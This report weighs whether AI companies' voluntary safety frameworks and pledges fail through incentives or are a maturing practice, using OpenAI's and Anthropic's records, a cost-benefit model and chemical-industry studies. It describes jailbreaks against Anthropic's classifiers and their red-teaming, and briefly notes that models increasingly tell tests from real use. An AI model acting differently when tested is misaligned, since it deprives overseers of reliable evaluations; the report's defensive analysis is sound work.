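# Is AI self-regulation systematically unreliable or still maturing? How to judge the record

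## What the two readings disagree about

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have largely set their own safety rules. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks, and promise to hold a model back until protections are ready. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still described most such risk management as voluntary in the second International AI Safety Report.

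The companies have kept some of these promises and fallen short of others. On one reading, the shortfalls come from incentives that voluntary promises cannot withstand, so they will continue. On the other, they come from inexperience and should go away with practice. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the companies promised, and to whom.

### How a safety framework works

The main instrument of self-regulation is the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is a typical example. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement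 (speeding up AI research).

For each kind, OpenAI sets two ability thresholds that trigger duties once a model reaches them. A model counts as "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and as "Critical" if it opens a route with no real precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal.

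If a model is rated High, OpenAI must keep it secure during development and may not release it until safeguards such as misuse filters, monitoring and security controls "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not it plans a release. It must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for that level. The bar on release and the halt are both pause commitments, which are promises to stop releasing or developing a model until the required safeguards exist.

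Suppose a new model scores above the preset mark on OpenAI's automated cybersecurity tests. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper tests. If it finds that the model has crossed it, staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and the remaining risk, and the group recommends releasing the model, gathering more evidence or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

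OpenAI therefore holds nearly every role. It writes the framework, runs the tests, judges the results and may revise the text, which it has committed to reviewing at least once a year. Its leadership appoints the members of the advisory group and can act without them. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants them and such testing is available and feasible. The framework also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if competitors do not match them. OpenAI may use the clause only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions are met, though it would benefit from using the clause.

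On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a coming model, Astra. Later that month it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the rating, described delays to parts of Astra's development and release, and judged its new safeguards sufficient. By 10 September, Astra was the company's most capable broadly deployed model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Outsiders took part in the testing, but OpenAI wrote the standard, applied it and decided that it had met it. OpenAI still uses the ratings. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the November safety documentation, in which OpenAI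 rated both of those newer models Critical for cybersecurity.

### The pledges behind the frameworks

Two sets of public pledges stand behind documents like this one. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The announcement survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The companies undertook to

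- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts;
- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do;
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
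- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the companies meant to follow them until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

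In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the policy institute GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the pledges did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find something alarming in its tests, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise to test. Ee and O'Brien also doubted how much force the pledges would have without legislation.

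The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went much further. The British and South Korean governments announced them with sixteen signatories, nine of which had also signed the White House pledges. The newcomers included Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable. If nothing could keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or release it. The same text lets companies change how they meet the commitments as the science develops, provided they explain the changes in public, so the signatories kept considerable freedom over how to carry out the strongest promise in the field.

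The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations signed later. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks before the summit, in September and December 2023 respectively. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

### What counts as a shortfall

A shortfall is any gap between a commitment and conduct. It takes four forms, which invented examples show most easily:

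- A company misses a duty when it fails to do what it promised. It undertakes to test its models every three months, and one test happens in the fifth.
- A company evades a duty when it arranges matters so that the duty never bites. It promises full testing of every "new model" and ships a far stronger system as an "update".
- A company reinterprets a duty when it keeps the words and changes their meaning. It promises "independent" review and decides that a team on another floor is independent.
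- A company removes a duty before it applies when it deletes the promise ahead of the event that would have triggered it. It drops a security requirement a month before finishing the first model that would have needed it.

The word implies nothing about motive. A removed duty may have been a bad rule, but its removal should still be counted. If only broken promises counted, a company that always edited its promises before it would break them would have a perfect record.

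Vague wording makes reinterpretation hard to prove. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's commentary on the 2025 version, called the listed protections against misuse reasonable in direction but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Two honest people can therefore look at the same release and disagree about whether it met the standard.

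Real cases also mix the forms. Anthropic's log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of the company's lapses in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Staff had also replaced a specified test of autonomy without updating the policy, though one reading of an ambiguous clause required an update. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and wrote a new version of the policy that extended the testing interval to six months.

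A sympathetic observer sees a company that audited itself, published embarrassing details and dropped a deadline that was producing rushed tests, while a suspicious one sees a company that dropped a rule because it conflicted with practice. The episode is too minor to support either reading strongly, since the three-day delay did little harm and meeting the deadline would have been little burden.

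### The readings

On the systematic-unreliability reading, shortfalls come from lasting incentives, so they will recur whenever a commitment conflicts with a company's interests. A company that holds back a finished model loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while rivals carry on. Since the company also interprets its own commitment, it will usually find a defensible way out when the commitment matters most, even if everyone involved is honest.

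On the growing-pains reading, shortfalls come from inexperience and immature methods, so they will shrink with practice. In 2023 nobody had a settled way to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or to decide how much protection was enough. Companies wrote rules for abilities that no model yet had, so some of those rules were bound to work badly. A company that corrects them in public is doing what a young safety discipline should do.

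On the cost-dependent reading, which takes something from each of the other two, companies get better at keeping easy commitments over time but still fail to keep demanding ones. Publishing a test report takes some staff time, while pausing the training of a leading model can put the company's position at risk. Many commitments fall in between. For example, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring of models in training and testing used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. People who hold the cost-dependent reading expect the same of demanding commitments as believers in systematic unreliability do, but they also think the improvement on easy ones is real and likely to last.

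This middle position is possible because the first two readings each pair a cause with a forecast, and the cause can be right while the forecast is wrong. If most duties cost little to meet, a record can improve on average without improving where it matters most. Incentives can also change. If customers, insurers or courts begin to punish broken promises, shortfalls caused by incentives may shrink. Inexperience may also persist. Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. If models improve faster than the methods for testing them, shortfalls could continue indefinitely even without bad incentives. So evidence against one of the two main readings is not automatically evidence for the other.

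### What depends on the answer

The practical question is whether governments should rely on voluntary practice, give it time, or replace it with binding rules. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

If growing pains explain the record, legislating early is more likely to be a mistake than waiting. A law requiring the tests used in 2023 would have locked in methods that the people who designed them soon abandoned. If incentives explain the record, waiting is worse, because the promises will fail just when a model is dangerous enough for them to matter, and another year of practice will not help. The reading that compliance depends on how burdensome a promise is suggests leaving the easy duties mostly to the companies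 and putting legal force behind the burdensome ones. To rely on voluntary practice permanently, a government would need evidence that companies keep promises even when doing so hurts their business. California and the European Union now require some developers to have frameworks, but neither has settled how much of the substance to leave to the companies.

An observation can favour a reading only if we know what that reading predicts, so this report sets out the arguments before the evidence. It presents the case from incentives, then the case from a young practice, then a test of how strongly an observation favours one over the other. It applies the test first to compliance scores because they cover many companies at once, though they mix easy duties with demanding ones. It then turns to changes in the rules, and after them to decisions to release a model or hold it back, where companies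 give up the most by keeping a promise. Next, it separates any remaining improvement into what companies did voluntarily and what the law made them do. Finally, it identifies the observations that would settle the dispute and judges how far the record up to December 2026 goes towards settling it.

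## The case that incentives defeat voluntary commitments

A company that holds back a new model while its engineers build safeguards may lose customers to a rival and some of its researchers to places where the work is moving faster. Brittney Gallagher bases her argument on these losses in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026). She writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher thinks the pressure to weaken a commitment grows with the commercial stakes, even if nobody at the company is negligent.

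The company also has to answer to whoever pays for its computing power. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made this argument in July 2024, in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*. Training a leading model costs so much that a developer depends on large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, on big investors, all of whom want a return. If Microsoft spent billions on a model that its partner might refuse to release, for reasons going well beyond legal liability, its shareholders could fairly ask why it had not backed a less scrupulous developer. Hermle and Leicht conclude that even a company founded to promote safety must behave like a profit maximiser, or its suppliers will move to other developers.

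The main example for this argument is the attempt by OpenAI's board to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days Microsoft was close to taking over most of OpenAI's staff and computing power, and Altman returned. The episode shows how much leverage a supplier has. It is weaker evidence about pause commitments, because the board was not enforcing one.

Hermle and Leicht probably overstate how far financial incentives determine what AI companies do. Investors funded OpenAI while it capped their returns, and they have funded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors may weigh aims other than profit. Hermle and Leicht accept that safety work often makes a better product, since customers want reliable models. But a long delay in releasing a finished model is a much larger sacrifice than most safety work, and does little for customers.

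A company under this pressure would still have trouble breaking its commitments if someone else ran the tests and controlled the rules. Gallagher mainly objects that the company usually does both itself, as OpenAI does. If it can't find a convenient interpretation of a rule, it can change the text. Hermle and Leicht predicted that frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because a framework binds a company only as long as its leaders want it to. Gallagher thinks Anthropic proved them right in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause.

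### The arithmetic of keeping a rule

A simple inequality captures these pressures. A company that weighs costs against benefits keeps a rule when

C < R + qF

Here C is the cost of keeping the rule, R is the reputational and internal value of keeping it, q is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, and F is the penalty if they do.

A reader's reply to the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (2024) lists what a company loses by breaking a promise. The company looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own employees, and it has to dismantle teams and procedures, which large organisations find hard. These losses belong in R. The reader also mentions liability for deceptive advertising and for misleading shareholders, which belongs in F because someone has to catch the company first. But public embarrassment also depends on somebody noticing, so counting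 all of it in R overstates how reliable a promise is.

With invented values of C = 100, R = 60 and F = 100, a one-in-five chance that outsiders detect a breach makes the right-hand side 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 80, so the company breaks the rule. An even chance makes it 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 110, so the company keeps the rule. The break-even chance of detection is q = (C − R)/F = 0.4. The company's decision changes with the chance of detection, even though the same people run it and their values haven't changed.

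Competition and impatient investors raise C, while self-grading lowers q. If C rises to 180, the company breaks the rule even when detection is certain, because R + F is only 160. If C falls to 20, the company keeps the rule even when there is no chance of detection.

The inequality leaves out the company's power to rewrite the rule. At q = 0.5, the company would rather follow the rule, at a net cost of C − R = 40, than break it and face an expected penalty of 50. But it could also repeal the rule before it applies. There would then be no breach to penalise, and the company would face only criticism for the repeal. If that criticism does less than 40 in damage, repeal is the company's best option. Better detection alone may therefore lead companies to repeal rules they would otherwise have broken.

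### What people inside Anthropic have said

Outsiders cannot measure C or R, so testimony from people who have felt the pressure is valuable. Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest account. He helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old version would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, while its rivals kept building, if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky also said he did not believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls.

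Karnofsky described pressure on how companies measure what their models can do. If a company must stop once a model can do a certain thing, whether it bears the cost of stopping depends on a technical question, and the evidence is often too thin to answer it. Karnofsky cited Anthropic, which turned on stronger protections against misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When evidence leaves that much room for judgement, a committee could settle on the answer that suits the company without anyone lying.

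Karnofsky's assurance that the pressure led to no unreasonable decisions deserves some weight, because he was close to those decisions. But outsiders cannot check it, and people under pressure are poor judges of how it affects them. He was also defending a rewrite he had spent about a year pushing for, partly because of that pressure. Still, his admission that the pressure existed is more believable because it is awkward for Anthropic.

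Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the competitive reason more bluntly when he told TIME that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (also quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, 2026). The revised policy includes much the same reasoning. This is close to what Hermle and Leicht predicted, and it comes from the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

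Karnofsky preferred to describe the rewrite as learning from design flaws, which is consistent with the view that self-regulation is still maturing. Some of the flaws he listed fit that view, such as security targets that nobody knew how to reach in time. But he also objected that the old policy seemed to ask one company to stop while others continued, a problem that more practice at testing models would not solve.

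### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Kaplan's remark suggests the obvious remedy of getting the competitors to slow down too. Whether that could work depends on what they want.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does best if it races while the other pauses, but both would rather pause together than race together. Without an agreement, both race. An agreement can get them to pause together, but each would still gain by cheating, so someone has to check compliance and punish breaches. Both companies have reason to want that enforcement.

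Karnofsky denies that AI companies are in this position. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he said too many developers have no wish to slow down. Some do not believe in the risks, and others may be comfortable taking them. He expected these developers to say "This is awesome!" if Anthropic dropped out, and to find recruiting easier. He thought progress would slow only a little even if everyone who shares his worries left the field.

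A rival's delight does not settle the question, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also be delighted to see a competitor pause. What separates the two situations is how the rival ranks a joint pause against a joint race:

| Outcome for the rival | In a prisoner's dilemma | As Karnofsky describes it |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the other company pauses | Best | Best |
| Both pause | Second | Third |
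| Both race | Third | Second |
| It pauses, the other company races | Worst | Worst |

A company with the preferences in the middle column would sign an enforceable agreement to pause, while one with the preferences in the right column would refuse, or sign and then interpret the text as loosely as it could. If many developers are like the second company, getting more signatures on voluntary pledges will not help much. Karnofsky similarly said in the interview that high assurance of safety would require everyone to comply with the same rules and that government policy would have to play an important part.

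Karnofsky's view warrants some caution because it is a claim about what other people want, and he supported it mainly with his own impression of the field. The view also suits him, because if the race were a prisoner's dilemma, joining it would be part of the problem, and he works for one of the companies in the race. His wife co-founded Anthropic and served as its president, which gives him a large financial stake in its success.

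Some developers may well be willing to wait while others are not. The success of an agreement would then depend largely on how far behind the unwilling ones are. If they trail by a year, the leaders could agree to wait a few months and lose little, but if one of them is at the frontier, its refusal could be enough to make the agreement fail. Karnofsky has allowed that a small number of developers far ahead of everyone else might slow down somewhat under policies like these.

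A company that pauses alone loses ground under either description, so the prediction about unilateral promises holds either way. The remedy, however, depends on which description is right. If companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, they could in principle fix self-regulation among themselves, provided they found a way to check on one another, but if Karnofsky is right, somebody has to compel unwilling companies.

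### What happened in the chemical industry

AI companies have kept safety frameworks for only about three years. The American chemical industry tried a comparable form of self-regulation for much longer, and economists could measure the results because the law required plants to report their toxic emissions.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies found that the public blamed the whole industry. In October 1989 their American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. A board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One code committed members to keep reducing waste and releases but did not say by how much. Each company set its own targets,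 assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report, which its chief executive signed but no outsider had to verify.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each one by how far above or below that estimate it was. They then compared the yearly improvement of members with that of non-members.

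Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and, in the simpler statistical models, improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That check is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. They also noted that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

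Companies chose whether to join, so the members in their comparison may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not show. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. An earlier version of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method with an imaginary case. If local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too. Nobody put pressure on the Louisiana plant, so a change in its pollution can be traced to membership. With this method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants in their sample was falling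 by about 4% a year, so the increase is equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

The exact size is uncertain because the earlier version found an increase in only some of its models. Neither research team found that the programme reduced pollution on average. Yet King and Lenox reported that the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over their study period, so an observer who saw only that total might have credited Responsible Care with the improvement.

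King and Lenox suggested how a safety programme could make its members perform worse. Membership makes careless companies look like careful ones and gives them something to point to after an accident, so outside pressure on them eases. In the inequality, the company gets much of R by making the promise, whether or not it does the work.

From 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory, which should have raised the chance of detecting violations. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities. One explanation is that detection does little when the penalty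 is small. Another is that inspectors checked companies against codes that never set an emissions level. Gallagher similarly worries that an auditor could truthfully report that an AI company had followed an empty framework.

The nuclear industry did better. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that American nuclear operators had greatly reduced the risk of accidents through their own association. But that association had a government regulator behind it. The association twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so each had less to lose from restraint. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation,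 and also need impartial checks on compliance.

AI companies differ from chemical companies in ways that could help them. The public of the 1980s barely distinguished one chemical producer from another, whereas a broken AI safety promise is attributed to a particular company. Many AI researchers also care about these risks and can easily find other jobs. Both facts should make R larger. But chemical plants' emissions were publicly reported in pounds per year, and nobody publishes an equivalent figure for how dangerous an AI model is.

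### How much the argument proves

Hermle and Leicht's claim that companies will discard inconvenient frameworks is too strong if taken literally, because companies do keep some inconvenient promises. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work took up staff time in many departments, and the resulting filters annoyed paying customers by blocking harmless requests. He doubts that Anthropic would have protected its models as well without something like the policy.

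Responsible Care itself provides another counterexample. The two economists who found that it raised pollution also found that it reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a study of 2,963 plants, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

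A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The programme's safety codes therefore helped companies do what was already in their interest. If that is right, AI companies should be good at keeping promises that protect their own business, such as guarding model weights from thieves, and worse at keeping promises that mainly benefit other people.

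The inequality fits all these cases, perhaps too easily. A believer in the argument can say that C must have been low whenever a company keeps a promise and high whenever it breaks one, so no outcome could prove the argument wrong. To test the argument, someone has to estimate C, or how much the company gives up by keeping a promise, before checking whether the company kept it. The estimate could use measures such as months of delay, lost sales or the share of computing power that a safeguard consumes.

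People who make the case from incentives also tend to conflate two conclusions, that voluntary promises will fail and that nobody should rely on them. The second needs much less evidence. Suppose eight companies have each promised to hold back a dangerous model, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its word. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all eight do so is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. Those odds are a poor basis for public safety when one release could cause a catastrophe. According to the Center for AI Safety, former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued for the second conclusion when they wrote that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves.

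Someone who attributes the shortfalls to immaturity could agree with Toner and McCauley about the present and still expect the promises to become dependable. Anyone who argues that self-regulation is systematically unreliable therefore has to show that the incentives will not improve with time, meaning that the cost of a pause (C) will grow at least as fast as the value of a good reputation plus the risk of punishment (R + qF). That cost does seem likely to rise as models earn more money. If it rises faster than R + qF, companies could get better at testing every year and still become less likely to hold back a model when the tests go badly.

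## The case that a young practice is improving

The cost of keeping a safety promise, C in the inequality, can rise, but it can also fall with practice. A company that has never built a filter against questions about weapons may need months to make one, so promising to hold back a model until the filter works risks months of sales. Once the company has a good filter, it can adapt that filter to the next model much faster. People who believe self-regulation is still maturing expect the cost of many duties to fall in this way.

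Those who think self-regulation is still maturing have a cycle in mind. A company writes a rule for an ability that no model yet has, and relies on tests that nobody has tried on such a model. When a model comes close, staff apply the rule and discover what is wrong with it. They then rewrite the rule and apply the better version to the next model. Anthropic planned for some of this in 2023, when it specified the safeguards for the next models in detail and left those for models several generations away largely undefined. It explained this approach when it published the third version of its policy in February 2026.

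### Which faults practice can cure

Some faults come from unclear wording. The White House pledges committed companies to reward outsiders who report problems in their systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) that the wording was vague enough to permit a scheme that ignored many problems with the models themselves. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's schemes all left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Clearer wording would have settled whether such schemes met the pledge.

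Other faults arise because a company lacks the people or methods to do what it promised. Anthropic, for example, has struggled to establish whether its models add to biological risk. Quick tests no longer settle the question because the models pass most of them, and more powerful models are available by the time a long laboratory trial finishes.

A target can also be unworkable. The early policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models from the best-equipped state hackers. RAND, a research institute, has concluded that nobody can currently reach that level of security and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

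Practice cannot fix unwillingness, which may at first look like any of these faults. A vague sentence in a pledge lets a company avoid paying for reports of jailbreaks, whether it misread the sentence or didn't want to pay. Once the sentence is clarified, a willing company changes its scheme, while an unwilling one looks for another loophole. OpenAI's scheme in 2024 excluded problems with its models altogether, although the pledge covered them, and that is harder to blame on the wording.

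It can be hard to tell whether a target was unworkable or the company was unwilling to meet it. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to withstand state hackers within about two years unless it paused development, perhaps for years, or accepted restrictions with a similar effect. So the target was perhaps achievable if Anthropic had made that sacrifice. He may have been right that the sacrifice was too great for one company to make alone, but that is a judgement about whether the target was worth it, and the case from incentives predicts that companies will decide it wasn't.

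### The first policy as a draft

Karnofsky always thought of the original policy as a "v1". In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to design such policies and persuade companies to adopt them. They set targets by asking what would make the risk low. He assumed that companies would object to anything impossible, and that if a target still looked impossible later, people would work something out.

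Instead, many people came to treat the policy as a binding promise, and changing it became slow. Karnofsky says he would have proposed a far less ambitious first version if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

He now thinks a good target is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. The last condition means the work should still look worthwhile later, compared with what else the same people could have done. He compares a company to a runner, who will finish a race faster by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. An impossible target can do harm, because staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

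The new policy, which no longer includes the pause commitment, follows this advice. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and has promised to grade its own progress publicly. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to meet them. Karnofsky admits that the policy does not guarantee that these documents will be good. He hopes that outsiders will compare them across companies and embarrass the companies that publish the worst ones.

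His advice is sensible for anyone managing a safety team, but it makes the record harder to interpret. A company that chooses goals it expects to reach will reach more of them, even if it is no more reliable than before. If Anthropic meets most of the goals in its roadmap, some of the improvement over the old policy will come from easier goals.

### How Anthropic built its stronger protections

The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 are the best example for the view that AI self-regulation is still maturing. The baseline, ASL-2, includes training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds defences against persistent misuse and against theft by sophisticated criminals. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear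 weapons. It also required ASL-3 if Anthropic had not established that a model was well short of that threshold.

Early in 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for ASL-3 protections not to need them. But the model had improved on some related tasks, so the company decided to have the protections ready for its next leading model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better in the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried. Anthropic released it with the new protections running, while still unsure whether they were necessary.

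The main worry was a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that gets past a model's defences on one question after another. Making a weapon involves many difficult steps, so an attacker needs sustained help, and a single leaked fact matters much less. Anthropic responded with a technique that Sharma and colleagues had introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Researchers describe which uses of a model are forbidden, borderline or harmless, generate artificial examples of each, and train separate language models to tell them apart. These classifiers then screen users' messages and Claude's replies, and block forbidden material as it appears.

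Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the company's classifiers initially covered only biological weapons and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. They found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic found fixes for them. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, a language model produces many variations on it, and staff retrain the classifiers on those. Anthropic aims to do this within days or weeks, so the classifiers can fail and be repaired many times a year.

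Karnofsky thinks researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required strong resistance to jailbreaks. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep their running costs low. Other staff handled complaints, decided which customers could have exemptions, and made sure that partner companies selling access to Claude used the same protections. Many of these people had more urgent priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared goal, and one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, was responsible for making sure they met it.

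The classifiers have since come to need much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a very simple detector monitors every exchange, backed by a larger classifier. It adds only about 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did, and refuses about one in 2,000 real queries. Attackers found no universal jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight test questions even half as fully as an unprotected model would. This is good evidence that practice can lower C, since the protection improved while the computation it needed fell.

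Karnofsky is less happy with the policy's effect on security. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to model weights. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and a thief could copy only a megabyte a second, the theft would take more than eleven days, and someone would probably notice. Karnofsky thinks this limit is a reasonable bet but worries that concentrating on model weights drew effort away from many duller improvements that would have made the company more secure overall.

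Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop its own technical experts, who had permission to use the weights, from stealing them. Karnofsky believes that was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such people, and he suspects Anthropic would have met that easier version even without the limit on data.

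Anthropic describes the overall cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. It started early and released Opus 4 with the protections in place, so the episode does not show whether it would have held back a finished model that lacked them. The voluntary rule did produce a useful safeguard, though even Karnofsky is unsure that the result deserved so much of the company's attention.

### From voluntary practice to law

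A voluntary rule might also be useful because a government can copy it. Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025) describes the usual path. Individual companies write internal policies, and governments then persuade the industry to make joint pledges. The practices that work become normal, and lawmakers can make them compulsory if some companies ignore them. Airlines followed this path when they adopted technical standards through their associations, and those standards later formed a basis for federal rules.

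Wildeford thinks lawmakers who skip these steps may write bad rules. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose reviews can take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects. A voluntary trial gives lawmakers some evidence that a requirement can work before they impose it on everyone.

Common practice can matter in court even without a new law. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do, so once most developers have adopted a safeguard, a company without it is in a weaker position if someone sues. This raises F in the inequality.

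Lawmakers have already adopted the idea of a framework. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all expect developers to write and publish one. In a proposal for federal rules, OpenAI lists the voluntary pledges and the state laws, including SB 315 in Illinois, as building blocks. But Karnofsky notes that no government has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under set conditions. He thinks governments can much more easily require what companies already do, which would explain why lawmakers started with written frameworks.

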